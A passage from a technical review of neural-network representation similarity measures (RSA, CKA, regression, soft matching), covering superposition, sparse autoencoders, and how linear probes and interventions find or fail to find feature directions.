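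Canonicalization also requires a neuron's outgoing weights, which researchers need to recognize whether the neuron contributes nothing, and brain recordings do not supply them. The theory also assumes that a typical function has only one minimal network, up to renumbering and rescaling the neurons. Yamins and Nayebi present this as plausible, not as a theorem that holds for every architecture. They leave it to future experiments to test whether canonicalized scores agree better in practice.

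### Recording from one part of a brain

The choice of recording site can also lower the score. In many brain areas, neighbouring neurons respond to similar things, so an electrode array in one place records many neurons of one kind and few of the others. This affects RSA and CKA in the same way as copying neurons.

Yamins and Nayebi calculate that if a layer has q patches with equally strong and unrelated geometries, the similarity between one patch and the whole layer is 1/√q, or 0.25 for 16 patches. A linear regression from the whole layer can still predict the patch perfectly. Recording more neurons from the same patch does not raise this similarity, whereas a random sample from the whole layer would approach the correct geometry as it grew. Canonicalization can reduce the weight of oversampled neurons, but it cannot recover features from an unrecorded patch.

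This may help explain why similarity measures disagree about which models resemble the brain. Yamins and Nayebi cite Soni and colleagues (2024), who found that many models' scores correlated at 0.73 between ridge regression and RSA, 0.67 between ridge regression and CKA, and 0.64 between RSA and CKA. Redundant neurons in the models and uneven sampling of the brain could each produce this disagreement, and the correlations don't distinguish between the two.

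The theory also predicts that, among networks that perform a hard task well, regression scores should track behaviour more closely than uncorrected RSA or CKA scores do. Bo and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in a collection of models. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the theory does not cover many of those models, because they had random filters and performed poorly. The prediction therefore remains untested on networks that perform a hard task well.

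### Which solutions fix the geometry?

Even without a nonlinearity, a network can learn one function with many different hidden representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out all of them for a network with two layers of weights, which computes

ŷ = W₂W₁x

The hidden activations are W₁x, or XW₁ᵀ for a table X with one input per row. The output weights can undo any invertible linear map of these activations, but the Gram matrix usually changes unless the map is a rotation.

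Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of solution that all reach the lowest possible training error. Three of them also minimize another quantity. In the table, ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Type of solution | What it also minimizes | Does the training data determine the Gram matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solution (GLS) | nothing | no |
| Least-squares solution (LSS) | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall map | no |
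| Minimum representation-norm solution (MRNS) | ‖XW₁ᵀ‖² + ‖W₂‖², the size of the hidden activations and the output weights | yes |
| Minimum weight-norm solution (MWNS) | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the size of all the weights | yes |

Least-squares solutions are the clearest case of networks that compute the same function with different representations. They all have the same product W₂W₁, so they agree on every input. General linear solutions are only guaranteed to agree on the training inputs and linear combinations of them.

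Suppose a network receives colour and shape, each coded as ±1, and must output both unchanged. One hidden neuron multiplies colour by a, the other multiplies shape by b, and the output weights 1/a and 1/b undo the scaling. Any nonzero a and b solve the task. If a² is ten times b², the network's CKA with the balanced solution (a = b = 1) is again 0.77. The minimum weight-norm solution minimizes a² + b² + 1/a² + 1/b², which gives a² = b² = 1. If the task instead required an output ten times as large for colour, the same rule would give a² = 10. In minimum weight-norm solutions, the task therefore determines the relative sizes of the hidden features.

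Braun and colleagues call a representation *task-specific* if the training data determine its Gram matrix and *task-agnostic* if the Gram matrix depends on the choice of weights. To show how much task-agnostic solutions can vary, they found a network that learned a hierarchy of categories for 16 items but whose hidden activations looked like an elephant when plotted as an image. In the minimum representation-norm solution for the same task, items that were closer in the hierarchy had more similar activations. The minimum weight-norm solution reflected both the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs. The two minimum-norm solutions have different Gram matrices unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

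The task determines the activations of a task-specific solution only up to rotation, so even when it fixes the RSA and CKA scores, it does not fix the feature directions.

### Similarity scores during a random walk

Braun and colleagues then simulated networks whose weights drifted while their performance stayed optimal. The task was a random regression problem with four training examples, six inputs, 16 hidden neurons and two outputs. For least-squares solutions, they added random noise to the weights at each of 100 steps, then used gradient descent and a further correction to return the weights to a valid solution. For the two minimum-norm types, they changed the rotation and any other part of the weights that the solution leaves free.

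At each step, they computed RSA between pairs of networks, using Euclidean distances and Pearson's correlation. If either network was a least-squares solution, the score fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks had learned the same function. If both were minimum-norm solutions, the score stayed constant, but it was below 1 when one network minimized its representation norm and the other its weight norm, even if both had learned the same function.

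The R² from linear regression also depended mainly on the types of solution involved, and only slightly on whether the networks had learned the same function. Least-squares solutions predicted other networks well because they also carried parts of the input that the task did not need. Minimum-norm solutions discard those parts, so they predicted least-squares solutions poorly. CCA and regression avoid the problem with copied neurons, but both can still give a low score when one layer has discarded information that the other keeps, because no linear map can restore it.

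In brains, the activity that a stimulus evokes can change over days while behaviour remains stable. In a related simulation, Braun and colleagues trained a linear decoder on the hidden activations at the start of the walk and kept it fixed. The decoder's error rose quickly, even though the network's output weights adapted and its function never changed. A shift in neural activity is therefore not enough to show that a brain area now does something different.

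### Robustness to noise

Many representations can support the same function, so something must explain why trained networks and brains often have similar ones. Braun and colleagues look for the explanation in the advantages of task-specific solutions.

Better generalization is not the reason in these linear networks. Minimizing the error on a second dataset, after solving the first, still leaves room for task-agnostic representations. Resistance to noisy inputs is not the reason either. Independent noise with variance σ² in each input raises the expected error by

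(σ²/2) · ‖W₂W₁‖²

This depends only on the product of the weights, so all least-squares solutions are equally robust, whatever their hidden layers look like.

Noise in the weights themselves has a different effect. Large hidden activations amplify noise in W₂, and large output weights amplify noise in W₁. With suitably scaled noise and n training examples, the expected error is

(1/2n) · ( ‖XW₁ᵀ‖² + ‖W₂‖² + constant )

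Apart from the constant, this quantity defines the minimum representation-norm solution, so only solutions of that type are optimal. In the colour and shape example, the sum of the two norms is 8 when a² = b² = 1/2. If we raise a² to 5, the network still computes the same function, but the sum rises to 24.2. Networks that are as robust as possible to noise in their weights must therefore have task-specific representations, while less robust networks have more freedom in how they represent their inputs.

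Braun and colleagues checked these ideas in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified the MNIST digits. They first repeated the elephant demonstration, using optimization to turn the hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same, although the network's exact outputs were not preserved.

The exact comparisons used networks trained from eight random starting points and four changes that preserve the outputs on the original inputs: rescaling neurons, copying neurons, adding neurons with zero outgoing weights, and changing the input weights in directions in which the training images have no component.

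| Change | Effect of input noise | Effect of weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| rescaled neurons | same as in the original network | test error rises faster |
| copied neurons | same as in the original network | test error rises faster, but copies partly average out the noise |
| added neurons with no effect on the output | same as in the original network | test error rises faster |
| changed weights from unused input directions | test error rises | same as in the original network |

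With almost no noise, none of the changes increased the test error. The simulations therefore agree with the linear theory on the main point, since noise in the weights penalized the expanded representations, but these representations did not prevent good generalization. The simulations are weaker evidence that robustness determines a unique geometry in nonlinear networks, because Braun and colleagues compared the trained networks with only four alternatives, and nobody has an equation for all the solutions of a general ReLU network.

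### Training a network to have a chosen CKA map

Davari and colleagues approached the problem from the other side by choosing the CKA scores first and then training a network to produce them. They started with a trained CIFAR-10 classifier and its CKA map M. They continued training with the loss

L = L_distill + λ Σᵢⱼ ln cosh(Mᵢⱼ − Tᵢⱼ)

The first term penalizes differences between the new outputs and the original network's. The second penalizes differences between the current map M and a target map T. Training lowered λ whenever validation accuracy dropped too far, and raised it otherwise.

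The scores could go up or down with little effect on test accuracy:

| Target | Accuracy with linear CKA | Accuracy with RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| none (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| high CKA between the first and last layers | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| high CKA between all layers | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| low CKA between all layers | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Training even made some networks' CKA maps look like a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a sword, and a bow and arrow. The maps matched these shapes imperfectly because the training gave priority to preserving the networks' outputs. Accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%.

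They also tested whether the block structure in the CKA maps of wide networks is necessary for good performance. They trained ResNet-34 networks that were two, four and five times the normal width to match the CKA map of a normal-width network, which removed the blocks. Accuracy changed from 93.9% to 93.3% at double width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. So the block structure reflects something about how those networks happened to represent the images, but they could classify nearly as well without it.

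These maps compare layers within one network, so they do not directly give a score between the original network and the altered one. They still show that the geometry changed, because the map would have stayed the same if every layer had kept its Gram matrix or only rescaled it. In the network with high CKA between all layers, the change included the class shift described earlier.

Nearly equal accuracy also doesn't prove that two networks compute exactly the same function. The copied neurons and the least-squares solutions are clearer examples of networks that do.

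These results do not imply that ordinary training often produces such extreme cases. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit linear CKA or earlier work that used it, and their caveat about the artificial shifts also applies here. Braun and colleagues do not model how a network reaches its solution, but they note that gradient descent may favour solutions with small norms, which would make the geometry more consistent. This would fit the test by Kornblith and colleagues, in which linear CKA almost always found the corresponding layers of networks that differed only in their random starting points. Networks that compute the same function are more likely to receive a low score when they differ in architecture or training method. Davari and colleagues advise particular caution with pretrained models from public repositories, because a researcher may not know how someone else trained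 them.

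## What happens to the score when a network has more features than neurons?

A network with two features and two neurons can represent each feature with its own neuron. A network with more features than neurons can still represent each feature as its own direction in activation space, but the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Two networks in superposition can encode the same features and still get a low CKA score if their feature directions overlap in different ways.

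Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, describe it with the equation

y = Az

Here z contains the values of n features for one input, y contains the activations of m neurons, and m is smaller than n. Each column of the matrix A is the direction of one feature. From here on, n is the number of features and d is the number of inputs.

Suppose an image may contain wheels, fur or text, and two networks with two neurons each encode all three features:

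| Feature | Direction in Network C | Direction in Network D |
|---|---|---|
| wheels | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| fur | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| text | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

If no image contains more than one of the three features, either network's activations are enough to identify the feature. But if an image contains both fur and text, the two cancel in Network C, so its activations are the same as for an image with none of the features.

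### When can a decoder recover the features?

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering many values from fewer measurements, guarantees exact recovery under two conditions. First, the features must be sparse, meaning that at most k of the n features are nonzero for any one input, with k much smaller than n. Second, the matrix A must approximately preserve the distances between sparse vectors. This restricted isometry property prevents two different sparse combinations from producing nearly the same activations, as happened with fur and text.

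A matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers has this property with high probability if m is at least on the order of k ln(n/k). For 1,000 features with 10 active at a time, this is 10 · ln(100), or about 46 neurons. Liu and colleagues note that the true threshold may differ by a constant factor.

The decoder has to be nonlinear to exploit the fact that most features are zero. A linear decoder does much worse. If the features are uncorrelated, the shares of their variance that linear decoders can explain add up to at most m, the number of neurons. With 100 neurons and 1,000 features, linear decoders can explain at most 10% of a feature's variance on average. So when Liu and colleagues describe the information as preserved, they mean that a suitable nonlinear decoder could recover it, not that a linear probe could.

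### The score compares how the features overlap

With y = Az, the dot product between the activations for inputs i and j is

K_ij = (Az_i)ᵀ(Az_j) = z_iᵀGz_j, where G = AᵀA

G is an n × n table of dot products between feature directions. Its diagonal holds their squared lengths, and its other entries measure how much each pair of features overlaps.

To derive the CKA between networks a and b, we put the feature values for all d inputs into an n × d matrix Z, so that K_a = ZᵀG_aZ and K_b = ZᵀG_bZ.

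1. Moving the last factor to the front of the trace gives tr(K_aK_b) = tr(ZZᵀG_aZZᵀG_b).
2. Assume that the features are white, meaning that they have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. With many inputs, ZZᵀ is then close to d times the identity matrix.
3. The numerator of CKA is therefore about d² tr(G_aG_b). The same step applies to the terms in the denominator, and d² cancels.

The result is

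CKA ≈ tr(G_aG_b) / √( tr(G_a²) · tr(G_b²) )

This is the cosine similarity between G_a and G_b. Liu and colleagues prove the same limit for RSA, which they define as the Pearson correlation between the upper triangles of K_a and K_b. The entries in these triangles average zero, so the correlation is a cosine similarity, and leaving out the diagonal makes no difference when there are many inputs.

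For Networks C and D, both G matrices have three ones on the diagonal. The only other nonzero entries are −1 for fur and text in Network C, and −1 for wheels and fur in Network D. The numerator of CKA is 3 and each squared norm is 5, so the score is 0.6, even though the networks encode the same three features.

Rotating the activations changes neither K nor G, so the score depends on the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them, but not on where they point.

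### Identical features, unrelated packings

To predict a typical score, Liu and colleagues suppose that both networks encode the same n features but that their matrices are unrelated. Each entry of A_a and A_b is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance σ². The numerator can be rewritten as

tr(G_aG_b) = ‖A_bA_aᵀ‖²_F

A_bA_aᵀ has m² entries. Each is a sum of n products of independent numbers, so its expected square is nσ⁴, and the numerator has an expected value of m²nσ⁴. For Gaussian entries, the expected value of tr(G²) is mn(m + n + 1)σ⁴. The ratio of the two expected values is

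CKA ≈ m / (m + n + 1)

With 100 neurons and 1,000 features, the score is 100/1,101, or about 0.09. These networks share every feature, but a researcher who obtained 0.09 might conclude that they share almost nothing, because two networks with no features in common would score 0.

The ratio of expected values only approximates the expected value of the ratio, but the approximation was good in simulations. Liu and colleagues drew 200 random pairs of matrices for each setting, and the predictions closely matched the average scores for RSA, linear CKA and linear regression. The scores kept rising with the number of neurons, even beyond the estimated threshold for recovering the features.

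Some of the drop comes from using Gaussian matrices rather than from superposition. With 1,000 neurons for 1,000 features, no features need to overlap, but the formula gives only 0.5 because random directions overlap anyway. If each network instead arranged its features so that the activations varied equally in every direction, and the two arrangements were otherwise unrelated, the expected score would be m/n, which is 0.1 with 100 neurons and 1 with 1,000. The two assumptions give almost the same score when there are many more features than neurons.

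Liu and colleagues point out that this is consistent with reports that smaller models have less similar representations, since a smaller model must pack its features more tightly. But a wider layer also gets a higher ordinary CKA score when there are few inputs, so a trend with model size is evidence for superposition only if it remains after debiasing.

### Fewer shared features, but a higher score

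Differences in packing can also make CKA rank pairs of networks in the wrong order of similarity. For example, two networks might each have three neurons and one feature per neuron, with the first encoding wheels, fur and text, and the second encoding wheels, fur and snow. They share two features out of three, so their CKA is 2/3, or 0.67. This is higher than the 0.6 for Networks C and D, which share all three features.

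Liu and colleagues call this *rank inversion* and simulated it on a larger scale. They compared pairs of networks that each had 1,000 features and shared 70% to 100% of them. The first network had 3k ln(1,000/k) neurons, and the second had between k ln(1,000/k) and 3k ln(1,000/k). They repeated the simulation with 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the features active at a time. At each level, some pairs with partly different features scored higher than a pair with identical features in which the second network was smaller.

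The Gaussian calculation shows how this happens. If each network has l features and they share a fraction u of them, the predicted score is

CKA ≈ u · √(m_a m_b) / √( (m_a + l + 1)(m_b + l + 1) )

With 50 features active at a time, k ln(1,000/k) is about 150.

| Neurons in each network | Features shared | Predicted CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 449 and 150 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 449 and 449 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 449 and 449 | 100% | 0.31 |

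The score still increases with the number of shared features when the networks' sizes stay the same. Ranking pairs of networks by score becomes unreliable when the sizes vary from pair to pair, for example when comparing small and large models by their similarity to a brain.

### Comparing recovered features instead of neurons

If packing more features than neurons into a network lowers the score, recovering the features before the comparison should raise it. The usual tool for recovering them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The studies here use TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest feature activations for each input and set the rest to zero.

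Liu and colleagues first tested a supervised version. They generated 1,024 features, with 32 or 64 active at a time, and used the true feature values to train one matrix to pack them into fewer neurons and another to recover them. They trained two such systems independently from different random seeds, then used linear regression to predict the second system's neurons, averaging the results over 50 seeds. Predictions from the first system's neurons got worse as the features were packed into fewer neurons. Predictions from its recovered features had an R² near 1 as long as there were enough neurons for recovery, and declined only below that point.

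This test used regression, which can mix recovered features back into the other network's neurons, but CKA cannot do this. In the Gaussian example with 100 neurons and 1,000 features, CKA between perfectly recovered features and the other network's raw activations would be only √(100/1,101), or about 0.30. CKA would reach 1 only if a researcher recovered the features of both networks.

In the unsupervised version, the SAEs learned to reconstruct the neurons' activations from those activations alone, and they recovered part of the lost alignment. Liu and colleagues gave them the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time, an advantage that SAEs trained on real networks don't have.

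The last test used two pretrained vision models. DINO learned from unlabelled images, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. Liu and colleagues compared 630 pairs of layers in both directions, which gave 1,260 scores. They trained the SAEs on 40,000 photographs. On another 10,000, they measured alignment as the correlation between a linear regression's predictions and the actual values. SAE features generally gave higher alignment than raw activations, as the theory predicts. The paper's abstract also mentions language models, but the experiments cover only these two vision models.

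### Soft matching before and after

The soft-matching score, which pairs individual neurons, should also fall when networks combine features into neurons differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work out two cases for uncorrelated features. In the first, one network has a neuron for each feature, and each neuron in the other mixes f features equally. Matched neurons then have a correlation of 1/√f, or 0.58 for three features. In the second, every neuron in both networks mixes two features, but the pairs differ. For example, one network combines features 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, while the other combines 2 and 3, then 4 and 5. Each neuron shares only one feature with its best match, so with equal weights the correlation is 0.5.

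They then checked whether training really produces different packings. They trained pairs of small autoencoders with 8, 16 or 32 neurons to reconstruct 64 features, each active 10% of the time. The two networks in a pair differed only in their random seed. These networks are simple enough that their weights show which features each neuron carries. Using only the features that both networks represented well, they matched each neuron with the most similar neuron in the other network. Almost every match had a correlation below 0.5, so the same features ended up in different combinations.

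The soft-matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons when it was computed between the features of SAEs trained separately on each network, instead of between neurons. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all the features, and the score approached 1. With 8 neurons, the score fell, possibly because the two networks had few features in common.

They repeated the comparison on image classifiers trained from different random seeds, where nobody knows the true features:

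| Network and layer | Soft-matching score with SAE features instead of neurons |
|---|---|
| ResNet50, middle layer | lower |
| ResNet50, deep layer | higher |
| Vision transformer, middle layer | higher |
| Vision transformer, deep layer | higher, with a larger gain than in the middle layer |

Longon and colleagues suggest that deeper layers represent more complex and sparser features, which are easier to put into superposition. In the middle of ResNet50, the features may already be fairly separate, so the SAE's errors may outweigh its benefits. This explanation would fit the results, but they did not test it independently.

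Linear regression gave mixed results. SAE features from one network generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But predicting one network's SAE features from the other's was less accurate than predicting neurons from neurons in every case except the 32-neuron autoencoders. If both SAEs had recovered the same features, this prediction should have been almost perfect. Longon and colleagues think the two SAEs' errors add up and the extra dimensions make the regression harder.

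SAE features also improved predictions of human brain scans, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer in the high-level ventral stream of the Natural Scenes Dataset. The researchers used SAEs only on the models because there was too little brain data to train reliable ones on the voxels.

### What if the features are not white?

Real features differ in variance and are often correlated. If C is the covariance matrix of the features, the Gaussian calculation becomes

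CKA ≈ m / (m + 1 + PR), where PR = (tr C)² / tr(C²)

PR is the participation ratio, computed for the features instead of the activations. White features have a participation ratio of n, which gives the earlier formula. But if 1,000 features have a participation ratio of 25, two networks with 100 neurons each score 100/126, or about 0.79, instead of 0.09. The score is higher because a few large components dominate the features' geometry, and two unrelated packings can both preserve the geometry of those components.

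RSA with distances, the more common kind, can also depart from the formula. The distance between two inputs depends on the lengths of their activation vectors as well as their dot product. If some inputs have more active features than others, their vectors tend to be longer in both networks, which raises the score. Suppose that each of 1,000 independent features is zero for 99% of inputs and otherwise +10 or −10 with equal probability. These features are white, so the formula still predicts a CKA of 0.09 for two networks with 100 neurons each, but the Pearson correlation between their squared Euclidean distances is about 0.7.

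The derivation also requires the network to encode features linearly. If the activations depend on a combination of features in a way that no sum of directions can reproduce, K_ij no longer equals z_iᵀGz_j. Liu and colleagues limit their claims to linear encoding and linear measures, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how widespread superposition is across architectures and brain areas.

### Are the packings in real networks unrelated?

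The prediction of 0.09 depends most on assuming that the two packings are independent. Liu and colleagues call this a worst case and note that networks with similar inductive biases may have correlated packings.

We can extend the calculation to correlated packings. Suppose that, after the best rotation, the entries of A_a and A_b have a correlation of r. The predicted score is then

CKA ≈ r² + (1 − r²) · m / (m + n + 1)

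With 100 neurons and 1,000 features, the score rises from 0.09 at r = 0 to 0.32 at r = 0.5 and 0.83 at r = 0.9. If the networks' packings are identical up to rotation, the score is 1, however tight the packings are.

There is some evidence that real networks pack their features in related ways. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* gives the example of the days of the week, whose feature directions form a circle. The need for features to share space would not predict this on its own. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that also reports circles for the months in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B.

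Lan and colleagues compared packings across language models more directly. They paired each SAE feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations on the same text were most correlated with its own. Then they applied RSA to the features' directions instead of to inputs, measuring distances between pairs of features within each model. If all the directions have the same length, the squared distance between two of them depends only on their dot product, which is an entry of G. This therefore tests whether features that overlap in one model also overlap in the other.

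The RSA score between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, two open language models from Google, was 0.195, compared with an average of 0.0004 for random pairings. SVCCA, which ignores some of the differences in angle and length that RSA detects, gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. So the packings are related, but much of the detail in the angles differs.

In the Gaussian model, the correlation between the off-diagonal entries of G_a and G_b is r². If this correlation were 0.195 for all features, the predicted CKA in our example would rise from 0.09 to about 0.27. That may be too high for typical features. Lan and colleagues removed features that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top words did not match, and cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs, probably the most similar ones. The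 two models also belong to the same family, so unrelated models might have less similar packings.

### Could SAE features score higher for another reason?

A higher score on SAE features does not prove that superposition had lowered the original score. In the DINO and CLIP experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the two SAEs together, with the loss

Σ over i, j in {a, b} of MSE( yᵢ, Dᵢ · TopK(Eⱼyⱼ) )

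Here E turns a model's activations into SAE features, and D turns the features back into activations. When i and j differ, the loss trains one model's features to predict the other model's activations, so the features would become better predictors even if neither model used superposition. The SAEs also had twice as many features as the model had neurons, and each feature was a nonlinear function of the activations. The regression could therefore fit relationships that it could not fit from the raw activations. Testing on new photographs guards against overfitting but does not remove this advantage.

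Longon and colleagues trained their SAEs separately, which avoids the first problem. They also ran comparisons with randomly initialized SAEs of the same design to check whether extra width and sparsity could explain the gains. They acknowledge that a trained SAE might construct new representations instead of separating the ones the network uses. Their small autoencoders provide better evidence against this, because the true features were known and the SAE features matched them more closely than the neurons did. This check isn't possible for the image classifiers, DINO or CLIP, whose true features are unknown.

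## What methods do find feature directions?

Rotating a network's activations moves every feature direction but leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so a method that finds feature directions has to use the activations themselves. It also needs a way to pick out a feature direction from all the others, which principal component analysis could not do for Network A. To pick one out, a researcher can label the inputs as red or blue, make an assumption about features (such as that only a few are active at a time), or change the activations and observe the output.

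| Method | What it needs besides activations | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves | labels | the neurons that follow a feature |
| Linear probe | labels | one direction per feature |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | the assumption that features are sparse | many directions without names |
| Intervention | a network that can be run, and usually a candidate direction | the effect on the output |
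| Stitching | a second network | a map between the two networks, and a score |

### Tuning curves

The simplest method is to correlate each neuron's tuning curve with the feature. In Network A, neuron 1 has a correlation of 1 with colour, so the colour direction is neuron 1's axis. Network B spreads colour equally over both neurons, so this method finds no colour neuron, even though colour can be read perfectly from the two neurons together.

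A neuron that prefers one function may also be a poor target for an intervention. Saha and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's variance in their recurrent networks came from each of two unrelated tasks. By this measure, 74% of the neurons in softplus networks specialized in one task, compared with 30% in tanh networks. But removing the tanh neurons that seemed specialized also damaged the other task, so the separation index was 0. Searching for better groups of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. Allowing rotations raised it to 0.37, and allowing any well-behaved invertible linear map raised it to 0.47.

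Finding those rotations and linear maps required information beyond the activations. The researchers trained each map so that one part of the transformed activity was enough to perform the first task and another part was enough to perform the second. For vision models, they used pairs of images that showed the same scene in different artistic styles, or different scenes in the same style. This separated content from style, but they tested the separation by retrieving similar images rather than by removing either part, so the result is weaker evidence about function.

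### Linear probes

A linear probe combines all the neurons. The ridge regression that read colour from Networks A and B was one such probe. Without its penalty on large weights, the least-squares solution for a centered feature y is

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

In both networks XᵀX is 4 times the identity matrix, so w = Xᵀy/4. The colour pattern has dot products of 4 and 0 with Network A's tuning curves, and 2√2 and 2√2 with Network B's. The probe therefore returns (1, 0) for Network A and (1, 1)/√2 for Network B, which are different directions even though the CKA between the networks is 1.

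A probe can only separate features that vary independently in its training inputs. If all the inputs are red circles and blue squares, Network A's activations are always (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and any weights that add up to 1 predict colour perfectly. The shortest such vector is (0.5, 0.5), which mixes colour and shape equally. Similarly, in language, word frequency correlates with part of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, uses this example to explain why a probe may detect something other than the property it was trained to read. Even if the probe detects the right property, later layers may never use that property.

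### Testing a direction by swapping activations

To find out whether a network uses a direction, we can change the activations along it and watch the output. One way is to take two inputs, a base and a source, and give the base the source's value along a unit vector v:

new activations = a_base + (v · a_source − v · a_base) v

Let the base be a red circle and the source a blue square. In Network A, swapping along (1, 0) changes (1, 1) to (−1, 1), the activations for a blue circle. In Network B, swapping along (1, 1)/√2 changes (√2, 0) to (0, −√2), which also represents a blue circle. Both swaps change only the colour. But if someone assumed that a CKA of 1 let them use Network A's colour direction in Network B, swapping along (1, 0) would give (−√2, 0), a blue square, so the edit would change the shape as well.

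Researchers can also search for a direction by its effect on the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts v by gradient descent until swaps along it produce the outputs expected for the source's feature value. Researchers therefore need to know the correct output for each swap.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared DAS with two kinds of probe, one fitted by ordinary least squares and one by ridge regression. They first explain why the ordinary probe can go wrong. If a principal component has variance σ² and covariance c with the feature, its weight in a probe fitted to n inputs is

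w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where λ is the ridge penalty and is zero for ordinary least squares. Suppose the feature has variance 1. One component has a variance of 10 and a covariance of 3 with the feature, so it accounts for 90% of the feature's variance. Another has a variance of only 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.003, and accounts for 9%. The ordinary probe gives them weights of 0.3 and 30, so it points almost entirely along the tiny component. With λ/n = 1, the weights are 0.27 and 0.003, and the probe points along the large one.

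The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B, an open language model, using 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", where the next digit gives the decade of birth. They also used a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, for which the correct prediction is always known. The table gives mean squared errors. For Llama, the intervention error is the difference between the decade the model predicts after a swap and the source's decade.

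| Model and method | Error in reading the feature | Error after intervention | Angle from DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, ordinary probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama, ordinary probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama, ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama, DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

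In both models, the ordinary probe read the feature most accurately but had almost no effect on the output. Its error on Llama was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe was less accurate, but its direction was much closer to the one DAS found. Control was still partial, since an error of 7.1 means Llama's predictions typically missed the source's decade by about 2.7 decades.

Testing the probe on new data does not always reveal the problem. It clearly did on Llama, where the ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training prompts to 0.38 on new ones. But in the small transformer, the ordinary probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on new sequences, even though it had no effect.

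Emneby and colleagues tried a range of values for the ridge penalty λ and kept the one that worked best in interventions. A penalty chosen for accuracy alone might not work as well, and too large a penalty moved the Llama probe away from the DAS direction again. Their theory explains why unpenalized probes fail but does not guarantee that ridge probes succeed. The experiments cover one large language model and features measured on a continuous scale, whereas most probes classify inputs into categories.

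Accurate probes can also find directions whose effects differ between models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models trained on both images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of both. Changing one direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B but no significant effect in BAGEL. Changing 16 directions in BAGEL did not produce a selective effect either.

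### Removing a direction does not always remove the feature

Another common test is to remove a probe's direction from the activations and see whether the network still performs its task. If the direction is a unit vector v, each activation vector a becomes a − (v · a)v. A large drop in accuracy seems to show that the network needs the feature, and no drop seems to show that it doesn't.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the activations may still encode the feature. Suppose a network has two identical colour neurons and a probe happens to read only the first. After we remove that neuron's axis, a new probe can read colour from the second neuron just as well. The network fails if the next layer uses the first neuron and is unaffected if it uses the second, but the activations still encode colour in both cases.

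Jiang trained small networks of five types on three tasks, such as tracking whether the number of ones in a binary string was odd or even. After he removed one probe direction, a new probe's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the original in 58 of 60 networks. In transformers that tracked nested brackets, removing the direction reduced task accuracy by nearly a third, but the new probe was still perfectly accurate.

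His alternative is iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020. It fits a probe, removes the probe's direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats until it reaches a limit or no linear probe does better than chance. As a control, he removed the same number of random directions.

The results were very different on the odd-or-even task and a task that involved combining permutations. Removing one direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random directions eliminated no more than 4%. The networks depended on something in those directions, although the single-direction test had suggested otherwise.

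This test often removed the maximum of 100 directions from layers of only 128 neurons, so it shows that a large subspace matters but doesn't identify a feature direction. On the bracket task, removing that many random directions was also very damaging. One network still solved the odd-or-even task after linear probes could no longer detect the feature, so it may have kept the information in a nonlinear form.

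A successful intervention can also be misleading. Makelov and colleagues (2024), cited by Jiang and by Emneby and colleagues, found that changing a subspace can alter the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Swapping in values from real inputs reduces this risk by avoiding extreme activations, but does not remove it, because the swapped-in value may never occur alongside the base input's other activations.

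### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only look for a feature that somebody has labelled. An SAE needs no labels. It turns an activation vector h into feature activations z and then reconstructs h from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)  and  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ keeps the feature activations non-negative, and in TopK SAEs it also selects the k largest. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, often with an added L1 penalty on the sum of the feature activations. Each column of W_dec is a candidate feature direction. A person or a language model must then infer what each direction represents from the inputs that activate it.

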